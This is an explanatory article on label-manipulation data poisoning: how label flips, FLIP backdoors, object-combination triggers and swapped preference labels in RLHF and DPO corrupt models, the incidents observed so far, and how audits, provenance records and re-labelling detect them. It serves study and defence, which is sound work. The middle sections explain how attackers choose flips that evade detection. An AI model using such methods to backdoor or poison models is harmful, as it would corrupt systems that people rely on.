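# Label manipulation attacks on supervised learning: how corrupted annotations are detected and why distributed datasets make them hard to catch

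## What label manipulation is, who can do it and what has been observed

A label manipulation attack changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. It is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. A label, or annotation, may be a single class such as "truck", a mask that gives a class to every pixel of an image, or a set of boxes that mark and name objects. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker replaces an example's class with a wrong one. A model trained on the altered data makes more mistakes in general, or makes the particular mistake the attacker wanted. The owners of large datasets seldom write the labels themselves. They rely on hired workers, users, partner organisations and other models, and an attack can come from any of these sources.

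### How a wrong label pulls a model off course

Supervised learning fits a model to pairs of inputs and labels. For each training example, a neural network computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the labelled class. This adjustment raises the labelled class's score in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's probability.

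Suppose a network classifying a photograph of a truck assigns 0.9 to "truck" and 0.1 to "car". Training on the correct label, "truck", raises the truck score by 0.1 units, while training on the false label, "car", lowers the truck score by 0.9 units and raises the car score by the same amount. The false label therefore changes the scores nine times as much as the true label would, and its effect is largest when the network was correct and confident.

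A single wrong label rarely changes what a model learns, because similar examples with correct labels outweigh it. The effect depends on the share of wrong labels among inputs that resemble each other. In a pool of 10,000 photographs, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, an attacker who changes 600 labels produces a poisoning rate of 6%, however the changes are distributed. If the attacker spreads them evenly, each class gets 60 wrong labels, 94% of the trucks keep the right one, and "truck" remains the label that best fits a photograph of a truck. If the attacker instead relabels 600 trucks as "car", 60% of the trucks carry that label, and "car" becomes the best fit.

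Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise outliers and poisoned samples with little loss of performance on ordinary ones. Bad labels can therefore cause small, local errors that a model's overall score does not reveal.

### What sets it apart from noise and from other attacks

Wrong labels also arise without an attacker, as when an annotator gets tired or everyone follows a guideline that puts pickups in the wrong class. Such errors are called label noise. A single noisy label can look exactly like a malicious one, since either could mark a photograph of a truck as "car". The two differ in where the errors fall. Honest mistakes tend to occur on blurred or ambiguous examples, or to follow a misunderstanding that someone can trace, while an attacker places errors where they do the most damage or where people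 are unlikely to look. No test on one label can establish intent, so in practice methods for finding tampering find wrong labels, and attributing those labels to an attacker requires a separate argument about who wrote them.

Other poisoning attacks leave the labels correct. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail an input attack called feature collision. The attacker picks a target image, then slightly alters photographs from another class until the network represents them almost as it represents the target. Training on these photographs teaches the network to put the target in the wrong class. A label audit would not catch the attack, because each altered photograph still shows what its label states.

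A much-cited spam experiment was also an input attack. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. According to Goldblum and colleagues, they filled spam with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. The attacker wrote the emails, but they were correctly labelled as spam.

In federated learning, many parties (clients) keep their own data, train on it locally and send model updates to a server that combines them. A malicious client can relabel its data and train as instructed. It can also carry out a related attack by skipping the data and sending an update made of invented numbers. This gives it more freedom, because the update doesn't have to be one that some set of labels could produce.

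Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, while a targeted attack causes chosen errors, such as classifying trucks as cars. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Most backdoor attacks alter both inputs and labels, but Zhao and colleagues list one method, FLIP, that alters only labels.

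### How researchers measure damage and detection

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on a test set whose inputs and labels the attacker never reached. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the truck example, suppose the clean test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 per class, and a model trained on honest labels gets 95% of every class right. A model trained on the attacked labels classifies 90 of the 100 trucks as cars, gets the other 10 right and is as accurate as before on the other classes. The attack success rate is 90%, and clean accuracy falls from 95% to 86.5%. If the attacker had picked something much rarer than trucks, clean accuracy would have barely changed, so evaluating a targeted attack requires both figures.

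Detection needs different measures. A detector gives every label a suspicion score, and the auditor checks the highest-scoring labels first. AUROC is the probability that a random bad label scores higher than a random good one; random scoring gives 0.5. AUPRC is usually calculated by finding, for each bad label in the ranking, the share of labels up to and including it that are bad, then averaging those shares.

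If a detector ranks ten labels from most to least suspicious and the two bad ones come second and fourth, there are 16 pairs of one bad and one good label. The bad label ranks higher in 13 of them, so AUROC is 0.81. The share of bad labels is 1/2 at second place and 2/4 at fourth, so AUPRC, the average of the two, is 0.5. If a hundred good labels then replace each good one, the two bad labels fall to places 101 and 202, among 800 good ones. AUROC is still 0.81, but AUPRC drops to 0.01, and an auditor has to read 202 labels to find both bad ones. A careful attacker would choose a small poisoning rate, so a paper that reports only AUROC may overstate how well its detector works.

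### Who can write a label

Outsiders can manipulate labels in several ways, which differ in what the attacker can choose and what traces the dataset's owner can see.

On a crowd platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people with an account take small labelling jobs for small sums. A worker controls the answers but usually has little say over which items come up. The dataset's owner sees the account, the answers and the time each one took, and can pay other workers to label the same items. Comparing workers' answers is the usual check and the basis of crowd voting, but it assumes that different accounts belong to different people. In *Attacks against machine learning*, which describes abuse of Google's systems, Bursztein (2018) mentions forums that routinely sell accounts and IP addresses.

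Labelling vendors recruit and manage annotators on a developer's behalf, and an attacker could become one by applying for the job. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who found such work through a LinkedIn post in 2024 and rated chatbot answers against a rubric for Outlier, a platform of the vendor Scale AI. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. A hostile rater in her position would control the ratings they submitted. The developer would see less of the rater's work than on a crowd platform, because the vendor does much of the checking.

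*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives a rare account of that checking, based on internal documents and interviews with contractors. The projects can involve more than ten thousand people, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and work finished very fast. They are told not to use AI-detection tools, because these are considered unreliable, and not to tell colleagues what raised the suspicion. These checks are sensible for catching careless work, but a saboteur who reads each item attentively and then picks the wrong answer would show none of these signs.

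Federated clients have the most freedom. According to Goldblum and colleagues, a client may control its inputs, its labels and the update it sends, although it holds only a small part of the training data and does not know what the other clients hold. The server receives the clients' updates but not their labels. If it uses secure aggregation, which cryptographically masks each client's update to protect privacy, it cannot screen individual updates either.

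Sometimes the annotator is a model. A developer may send unlabelled data to a stronger model, the teacher, and train a student model on its answers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes this arrangement as a form of theft, in which someone repeatedly queries a private model and uses its outputs as labels for a copy. Even when the use is legitimate, whoever runs the teacher, or has tampered with it, decides the labels. The student's developer sees the answers, perhaps with confidence values, and can ask again, but a teacher with a consistent bias will repeat its wrong answer. Checking against a second, unrelated model would help more. A model's labels can also enter a dataset without the owner choosing to use them. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many Mechanical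 Turk workers had begun to let AI do their labelling, so an owner who pays for human labels may instead receive those of an unknown model.

People can submit user reports and ratings without being recruited as annotators. A click on "report spam" or "not spam" becomes a label, as does a star rating. Unlike a crowd worker, an attacker can choose which item to label as well as what label to give it, and can repeat this from as many accounts as they can afford. In a 2017 case that Bursztein recounts, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in the Play Store and the App Store. Fake users can also push an item up, as Goldblum and colleagues note for recommendation systems. The system's owner can see accounts, addresses, timing and volume, and can cap what any one account contributes. Bursztein recommends either such a cap or giving a user's reports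 less weight as their number grows.

Preference labels, which developers use to tune chatbots, are open to several of these routes. A rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers commonly train a reward model on these marks, which gives each answer a score *r* and puts the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Swapping the two marks reverses the direction of the training step, just as flipping a class label does, but it is harder to catch because honest raters also disagree about which answer is better. Thumbs-up buttons give attackers another opportunity. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, found that users must prompt the model before giving feedback and cannot revise the feedback later. It also notes that each response is likely to be unique, which makes direct comparison difficult.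 An attacker can therefore choose the prompt, and the provider will probably have no second rating of the same answer. Hilel and colleagues' *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) treats user feedback as a way to inject knowledge into a model that then serves everyone, and cites earlier work on corrupted preference data, including *Best-of-Venom* (2024) by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Both are research papers, not reports of attacks in the wild.

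### What has happened outside the laboratory

A survey of industry practitioners, cited by Goldblum and colleagues, found that organisations fear data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Public reports of attacks on labels specifically are few and vary considerably in quality.

The best example of label manipulation in practice comes from Gmail. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew its filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". His team counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is label manipulation in a pure form, since the reports left the messages unchanged and served only to shift the line between wanted and unwanted mail. Bursztein's first-hand account is good evidence that organised attackers try this, but he doesn't say whether any of the four attempts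 worked.

A less clear case involves VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files to be checked by many antivirus products. According to MITRE, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 percent similar. Someone had produced these variants by running the original file through *metame*, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some variants would not run but were still labelled as members of the family. The original write-up, filed in the catalogue's repository as *added VirusTotal case-study*, makes the stronger claims that most of the files would not run, that several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware anyway, and that the variants poisoned the dataset used to train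 detection models.

MITRE classifies the case as an incident by an unknown actor. The uploads and the verdicts are well described, but the purpose is a guess, and neither account reports any measured harm to a model. The case is a poor example of label manipulation in the strict sense, because the attacker made new files and the vendors' own products attached the questionable label. A broken copy of ransomware arguably deserves the family name anyway. The case does show how an outsider can introduce wrong labels without editing any directly, by giving an automatic annotator inputs that it handles badly.

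More recent evidence comes from contractors whom Cox interviewed in September 2026. Employers had dismissed several people working on OpenAI's models for using AI to do their work. One contractor described such dismissals as constant. Another admitted using AI, said they had needed "a little boost" and showed what they presented as a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Such careless labelling may damage a model, but nobody in these accounts intended that.

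In the same article, a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training and at other times chose at random without looking. The claim is anonymous and unverified. If it is true, the deliberate choices were an untargeted label-only attack from inside a vendor's workforce, and the random ones were plain noise, presumably submitted under the same account. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, which is a reasonable view if the flips are scattered.

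MITRE gives training data poisoning the maturity grade "Realized", above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated". This grade is of little help in judging label manipulation, because the entry also covers added, removed and altered samples and manipulated feedback. From the cases above, it is fair to conclude that attempts to manipulate labels have certainly occurred, at least against a large mail filter, and that deliberate sabotage by paid annotators is plausible, though the evidence is thin. None of these accounts documents how much accuracy a deployed system lost. That is weak reassurance, because an owner whose test labels came from the same source as the training labels might not have noticed a loss.

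### Why a test set from the same pool hides the damage

The usual way to get a test set is to shuffle the labelled data and hold back a tenth. If an attacker changed labels before the split, the test set will have the same kinds of wrong labels in about the same proportion. In the truck example, about 60 of the 100 trucks in the test set would be labelled "car".

On that set, the attacked model classifies 90% of trucks as cars, so it agrees with about 54 of the 60 false labels and 4 of the 40 true ones. With 855 correct answers on the other classes, it scores 913 out of 1,000, an apparent accuracy of 91.3%, when its true accuracy is 86.5%. A model unaffected by the attack still classifies 95% of every class correctly. It agrees with 38 of the 40 true truck labels and, if its few errors on trucks go to classes other than "car", with none of the 60 false ones, so its apparent accuracy is 89.3%.

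| | Accuracy on the corrupted test set | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the attack | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Model that resisted it | 89.3% | 95.0% |

So the corrupted test set ranks the damaged model first. An engineer who uses it to compare training methods, or to test a defence against label flipping, will reject the method or defence that works.

The remedy is a set of examples whose labels someone has verified through a channel the attacker could not use. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content, which a new classifier must classify correctly before it goes into production. He also advises comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic, for instance by running the new one alongside without acting on its output. This comparison needs no labels, but it shows only that something changed, and a patient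 attacker can keep the change between any two versions small.

A golden dataset, whose labels have been verified, can help detect an attack only if it contains enough of the kind of input under attack. If that kind makes up one in a thousand inputs, a random golden dataset of 1,000 examples will contain about one case and has a 37% chance of containing none. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because a backdoored model can get a perfect score on a correctly labeled golden dataset if none of the examples contains the trigger.

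## How an attacker chooses which labels to change

An attacker who can change only a limited number of labels must choose which ones to change. The simplest method is to pick them at random, but nearby examples with correct labels outweigh most of these changes. Changing the same number of deliberately selected labels can do far more harm.

### Twenty emails and four flips

Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words in each email. Its training set has twenty emails, numbered from 1 to 20 by how many such words they contain. Emails 1 to 10 are legitimate and emails 11 to 20 are spam. The filter learns the single cutoff that contradicts the fewest labels. With correct labels, the cutoff falls between 10 and 11 and contradicts none.

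An attacker who flips four labels at random might hit emails 3, 8, 14 and 19. The old cutoff now contradicts four labels, but any other cutoff contradicts at least five, so the filter doesn't change. If the attacker instead labels emails 11 to 14 as legitimate, the best cutoff moves to between 14 and 15. Four in ten spam messages now get through, and accuracy on new mail of the same kind falls from 100% to 80%. Splitting the four flips across the cutoff, by labeling 9 and 10 as spam and 11 and 12 as legitimate, would do half as much damage.

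The effect of flipping a label also depends on which other labels the attacker flips. Relabelling email 14 alone achieves nothing, because a cutoff above it would contradict the labels of emails 11, 12 and 13. Once the attacker has flipped those three, flipping email 14 lets another spam message through. An attacker therefore can't find the best set by testing each flip separately and taking the top four.

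The filter trained on the chosen flips matches all twenty of its training labels, while the one trained on random flips fails to match four. An engineer who looked only at training accuracy would therefore suspect the dataset with random flips instead of the one with chosen flips.

### An optimisation with training inside it

Researchers write the attacker's choice as an optimisation with two levels. Let *y* be the true training labels, *z* the labels the attacker hands over, and *f_z* the model the victim gets by training on *z*. With a budget of *k* flips, the attacker solves:

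maximise over *z*: Loss(*f_z*, clean data)

where *f_z* minimises Loss(*f*, training inputs with labels *z*), and *z* differs from *y* in at most *k* places.

The second line is the victim's ordinary training. It makes the problem hard because the attacker has to train a new model for each candidate set of flips to learn how much damage the set does. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training examples by checking all of the more than 7×10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

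The attacker usually lacks the victim's clean test data as well, so they use the training inputs with their original labels as a substitute. The attacker cares about the number of errors, but *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that the losses used in training are only upper bounds on that number. A search that maximises such a loss may produce a few very large errors when many small ones would serve the attacker better.

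### Attacks on support vector machines

In the early experiments, researchers attacked support vector machines (SVMs), which were then common in spam and malware detection. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. The boundary is straight with a linear kernel and can curve with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The training penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y·f*(*x*)), where *y* is +1 or −1 and *f*(*x*) is a score that grows with distance from the boundary.

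The hinge loss depends on how far an example is from the boundary, whereas the email filter only counted contradictions. Flipping the label of a correctly labeled example with a score of 3 raises its penalty from 0 to 4. For an example close to the boundary, with a score of 0.2, a flip raises the penalty only from 0.8 to 1.2. False labels on clear cases therefore affect an SVM more than those on borderline ones.

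In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov generated many candidate sets of label flips, trained an SVM on each and kept the set that caused the most errors. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) describes how the attack drew these candidates: it favoured examples that the original SVM classified reliably, and it coordinated flips in the two classes so that the boundary would rotate.

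Xiao and colleagues had meanwhile replaced trial and error with an easier optimisation, in an attack called ALFA. It looks for labels that the original model finds badly wrong but a retrained model fits well:

minimise over *z*: Loss(*f_z*, *z*) − Loss(*f_y*, *z*)

Both losses are measured on the training inputs, and *f_y* is the model trained on honest labels. If the difference is large and negative, retraining has changed the model substantially. In the email example, the original filter contradicts all four false labels and the retrained filter contradicts none.

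ALFA also lets each label be partly flipped, by any fraction from 0 to 1. It then alternates between fitting an SVM to the partly flipped labels and choosing the flips that most help the attacker against that SVM. Standard solvers do both steps quickly. When the process converges, ALFA turns the largest fractions into full flips. This took about three seconds for 300 examples, but nobody knows how close the result came to the best possible attack, because the exhaustive search never finished.

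In one test on artificial data, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels. Random flips hardly changed the error of an RBF SVM. ALFA raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping the examples nearest the decision boundary, which the researchers used to imitate a careless annotator, did the least harm.

They then took ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each, and measured how many labels an attacker had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. With the RBF kernel, random flipping required between 6.6% and 41.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. ALFA required between 2.2% and 22.3%, the lowest figure of any method on all ten datasets. They also claim an advantage for ALFA with the linear kernel, but those figures are less clear. Flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary took fewer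 flips than ALFA on four datasets and the same number on a fifth, so an attacker may not need an elaborate search when the boundary is straight.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later added other search methods, including one that built up groups of flips that worked well together. On samples of 500 from five real datasets, flipping 20% of the labels with ALFA or the newer methods generally brought the error close to 50%, while with random, nearest or furthest flips it hardly reached 30%.

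These percentages are a poor guide to large datasets because, with the RBF kernel, the share of labels ALFA had to flip rose with the size of the training set. On one dataset it rose from 1.4% with 100 examples to 3.9% with 300. Xiao and colleagues also adapted ALFA to attack an SVM that Biggio's team had designed to tolerate label noise. The SVM coped with random wrong labels, but labels chosen by the attack still degraded it badly. A method's success against noise is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attack.

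### Faster search for neural networks

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, applied ALFA's objective to neural networks with two classes, 0 and 1. Their attack, Falfa, relies on the fact that cross-entropy is linear in the label. Suppose the original network gives an example probability *p* of belonging to class 1, and the retrained network gives it *p′*. Labelling the example 1 instead of 0 changes the attacker's objective by

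log((1 − *p′*)/*p′*) − log((1 − *p*)/*p*)

The change is negative, as the attacker wants, whenever *p′* is greater than *p*. Choosing flips within a budget then becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Since every flip counts equally against the budget, the solution is to take the flips with the largest gains until the budget runs out. Falfa starts from random flips, retrains the network, chooses flips again, and repeats until the labels stop changing, which took two rounds on average.

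Chang and colleagues tested random flips, ALFA and Falfa on ten tabular datasets at a poisoning rate of 10%. Random flips lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points. Averaging their results for the other two attacks gives a loss of 7.4 points for ALFA and 7.6 for Falfa. ALFA chose its flips using an SVM and Falfa used a neural network, so the comparison isn't exact, but Falfa's improvement over ALFA is evidently in speed rather than damage. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406.

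The experiments also show the same effect on training accuracy as the emails did. Training and test accuracy fell together as random noise increased. With the chosen flips, test accuracy fell but training accuracy fell less, and on one difficult dataset it rose. The objective encourages this because its first term rewards labels that the retrained model can fit. A model that fits its training labels easily therefore doesn't show its owner that the labels are sound.

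### Steering training one step at a time

Retraining a large network for every candidate set of flips takes a lot of computation, so some attackers consider only how the labels affect the next training step. Each step moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), an attacker intercepts the labels in every training round and may flip a fixed share of those within reach. An untargeted attacker picks the labels whose gradient is least aligned with the honest one, while a targeted attacker picks labels that push the parameters towards values chosen in advance.

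The effect of flipping a preference label is particularly easy to calculate. If a model gives probability *p* to the answer the rater preferred, an honest label raises the margin between the two answers in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a swapped label lowers it in proportion to *p*. The difference is always (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1, whatever the value of *p*. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this to attack direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient. The attacker looks for a set of flips whose vectors cancel the gradient at the model they want, so that training converges to that model.

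Finding the exact set again requires a search over combinations. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses a greedy version to test defences. The attack repeatedly adds the flip that best matches what remains of the target, and it uses a weaker target if the budget is too small for the full one. The vectors stay fixed only if the margin is linear in the parameters, which is not true for a whole language model, so the calculation is approximate in that case.

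### FLIP: a backdoor planted through labels

An attacker who controls only labels can't add a trigger to the training images, but can still make a model learn to respond to one. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced an attack called FLIP that does this. It chooses labels for clean images so that the victim's training follows the path of a model trained on images that contain the trigger.

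The attacker first trains such a model, called the expert, in private. In the main experiment, its training data included pictures of trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern and labelled "deer". The victim never receives the expert. The attacker only records its parameters during training and the batches of images it was trained on.

The attacker then takes a recorded set of parameters, θ, and compares two possible training steps. A step on the expert's batch, triggered images included, leads to parameters θ₁. A step on clean versions of the same images, with labels the attacker can adjust, leads to φ. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

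‖θ₁ − φ‖² / ‖θ₁ − θ‖²

This is the squared gap between the two results divided by the squared length of the expert's step. If the gap were zero at every step, training on clean images would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

The labels at this stage are soft, so an image might count as 70% truck and 30% deer, but an annotator normally has to give each image one class. The attacker therefore scores each image by how strongly its soft label favours a wrong class over the right one, and flips the labels of the highest-scoring images, up to the budget.

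Jha and colleagues tested FLIP mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels, a ResNet-32 network classified 99.8% of triggered trucks as deer. Clean accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 89.9%. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack and got 99.7%, with clean accuracy also falling by about three points. Jha and colleagues reached 54.9% with only 300 flips. Planting the backdoor by relabelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP.

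The attack's success varies with the trigger and the network. With 1,500 flips, a trigger that altered three pixels succeeded on only 29.9% of images, and the wave pattern reached 69.5% on a different network, VGG. Dey and Islam's single run with a corner-patch trigger reached 32.4%, far below the published 99.9%. Their patch changed nine pixels in total, while Jha and colleagues describe a nine-pixel patch in each corner, so the run may not have tested the same trigger.

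FLIP can flip labels from any class in the training set, but its flips still cluster. In an attack meant to make a model classify dog images containing the trigger as cats, Dey and Islam found that 1,416 of the 1,500 flips fell on dog images and 1,499 carried the label "cat". The flips in the truck attack were less concentrated, with 1,297 on trucks and 1,209 carrying the label "deer". A defence that assumes a single source class and a single false label would miss hundreds of bad labels in the truck attack.

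CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the dog attack leaves about 3,600 labelled "dog" and 6,500 labelled "cat". Anyone who knew that the classes should be equal would notice at once. Most datasets have no such known balance, so no one could detect the attack from the class counts.

An attacker has more freedom when the annotator is another model, because this teacher model can return soft labels directly. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor in the teacher was not enough: the teacher's attack success rate was 99.9%, but that of the student trained on its labels was 0.2%. A variant of FLIP called softFLIP, which sends the optimised soft labels without rounding them, planted the backdoor in the student and was stronger than FLIP.

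### Ordinary objects as the trigger

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, avoided the unseen-trigger problem by choosing a trigger that already appears in the training images. They attacked multi-label models, which list everything they recognise in a picture. The attacker chooses a combination of objects as the trigger and changes the annotations only on images that contain it.

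For example, an attacker could delete the label "person" from every street photograph that contains a bus, a bicycle and a dog. A model trained on these annotations may learn to overlook people in such scenes while finding them elsewhere. According to Jha and colleagues, the attack can make a model miss an object, report one that isn't there or mistake one object for another. The attack involves no optimisation, and the attacker can trigger the backdoor without editing an image, by arranging the objects in front of a camera or waiting for them to occur together.

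A rare combination requires few changes but gives the model few examples to learn from. A common one is easier to learn but causes errors in everyday use that somebody may report. This kind of backdoor can also measurably lower clean accuracy if the verified test set has enough pictures with the combination.

The method loses most of its effectiveness when each image has only one label, because the attacker has no label combinations to choose from and can only relabel random images of one class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) studies this single-label setting, again with unaltered images and a limited share of false labels. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut, a feature the model learns to rely on instead of the object itself.

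### What the attacker must know and what an auditor can find

The SVM attacks assume the most knowledgeable attacker. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the training data and the learning method to measure the worst case. Chang and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can access the training data and knows the model's architecture.

FLIP can work even when the attacker doesn't know the architecture of the victim's model. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 achieved 98% success against a ResNet-18, and 40% when the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. The attack is more sensitive to the share of the victim's training images the attacker has, although it weakens gradually as that share falls. This sensitivity does little to protect a public image collection, because anyone can download the images.

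An attacker also needs access to the labels they have chosen. A crowd worker who labels a random tenth of CIFAR-10 would see only about 150 of FLIP's 1,500 images. Even the 150 highest-scoring flips gave a success rate of 12.4% in Jha and colleagues' main test. Colluding workers could cover more of the dataset, and a vendor who handles all of it could change all 1,500 labels.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What an auditor may find |
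|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Access to some labels | Errors spread over all classes, many of them obvious |
| ALFA and Falfa | All training inputs and labels, and the type of model | Labels that an honestly trained model finds badly wrong, but that a model trained on them may fit well |
| FLIP | The trigger, much of the training data and the means to train an expert | Often a cluster in one pair of classes, though nothing in the method guarantees it |
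| Combination of objects | The annotations showing which images contain the combination | The same label missing or added across images of one kind of scene |

Looking for images that resemble the trigger is unlikely to expose FLIP. Jha and colleagues tried flipping the labels of the images whose pixels were most similar to the trigger, and this worked about as well as choosing at random. FLIP's selection worked much better, so it must depend on something other than visible resemblance. How well statistical detectors find these flips depends largely on where they get their features, as the experiments on scoring individual labels show.

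Distance from the decision boundary is a more useful clue against attacks on SVMs. Flipping the labels of clear cases tends to damage an SVM more, and a person who checked those labels again would recognise them as wrong. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, flipping the examples nearest the boundary was the least effective strategy, although false labels on such borderline cases can pass for honest mistakes. Whether the most damaging flips are easy to spot depends on the learner. In the email filter, the four most damaging flips were also the four spam messages that looked most like legitimate mail.

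## Re-labelling samples and keeping records of who labelled what

The most direct way to audit a dataset is to have someone label part of it again and compare the answers. This requires no model, but it does require a checker the attacker doesn't control, which rules out the vendor that supplied the labels. The owner also needs records of where each label came from to trace a wrong one to its source.

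### What to record for each label

Suppose a checker finds 40 trucks labelled "car". If the dataset's owner has kept the history of every label, they can see whether the 40 came from one account, one delivery or one afternoon, and re-check everything else from that source. With only the images and final labels, the owner can correct those 40 but won't know where to look next.

| Record | What it allows later |
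|---|---|
| Annotator's account | Comparing error rates between people, and re-checking everything one person labelled |
| Vendor | Telling one bad worker from a problem across a whole supplier |
| Batch | Rejecting or re-labelling one delivery and keeping the rest |
| Time | Finding bursts of answers, and matching errors to a break-in or a change of staff |
| Version of the tool and guidelines | Tracing honest mistakes to a faulty default or a misleading instruction |
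| Later edits and who made them | Restoring the first answer, and finding labels that someone changed after review |

When several people label the same item, the owner should keep each person's answer as well as the result of the vote. An auditor is often most interested in the dissenting answers.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one label gives the file a different code, so an owner who stored the original code somewhere safe can tell whether anyone has edited the file since. A digital signature also identifies the signer, because only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

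*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both re-labelling samples and keeping records of who labelled what. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Owners should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Every change should be logged in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. For labels, one signature should cover the image's hash, the label and the annotator's identity. If it covered only the label, an attacker could attach a validly signed "car" label to a photograph of a truck.

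None of this shows that the label was right in the first place. An annotator who labels a truck "car" and signs the label leaves a flawless record. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin, likewise cannot by themselves establish that the content is "true".

The agencies discuss Wikipedia as an example. It publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so a vandal can edit a page shortly before one is taken. The snapshot's hash will still match when someone checks it later, because the vandalism was already there. The suggested remedies are to randomise the order of the snapshot or to freeze edits long enough for people to review them, and the agencies note that these depend on curators who can recognise a malicious edit. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so someone who has bought an annotator's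 account can sign as that annotator.

### How many labels to check

If an attacker has altered a share *p* of the labels in a large dataset, a random sample of *n* labels contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3/*p*. At 3% altered labels, this gives 99 checks. At 0.3%, it gives 998. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a small batch, the formula asks for too many checks, because every label the auditor rules out leaves fewer places for the bad ones. If three labels in a batch of 1,000 are bad, 631 checks are enough.

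These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrong label. If the checker recognises only a share *s*, then *p* × *s* replaces *p* in the formula. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one annotator label images from part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection that is difficult for image classifiers, without seeing the existing labels. The annotator's answers indicated that 41% of the existing labels were wrong. Guo raised this to 57% to allow for errors the annotator had missed, which implies that the annotator caught about 72% of the wrong labels. Two vision-language models did worse as checkers on another collection, ImageNet-A, where they flagged 4% of the labels as wrong, compared with 10% based on the annotator's answers.

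| Share of wrong labels the checker recognises | Checks needed if 3% are altered | Checks needed if 0.3% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 998 |
| 70% | 142 | 1,426 |
| 40% | 249 | 2,495 |

Finding no wrong labels in a sample doesn't rule out a small attack. If a perfect checker finds nothing wrong in 99 labels, the owner can be 95% confident that the altered share is below about 3%. The smaller of the FLIP backdoors described earlier altered only 0.6% of labels and still succeeded on more than half of the triggered images.

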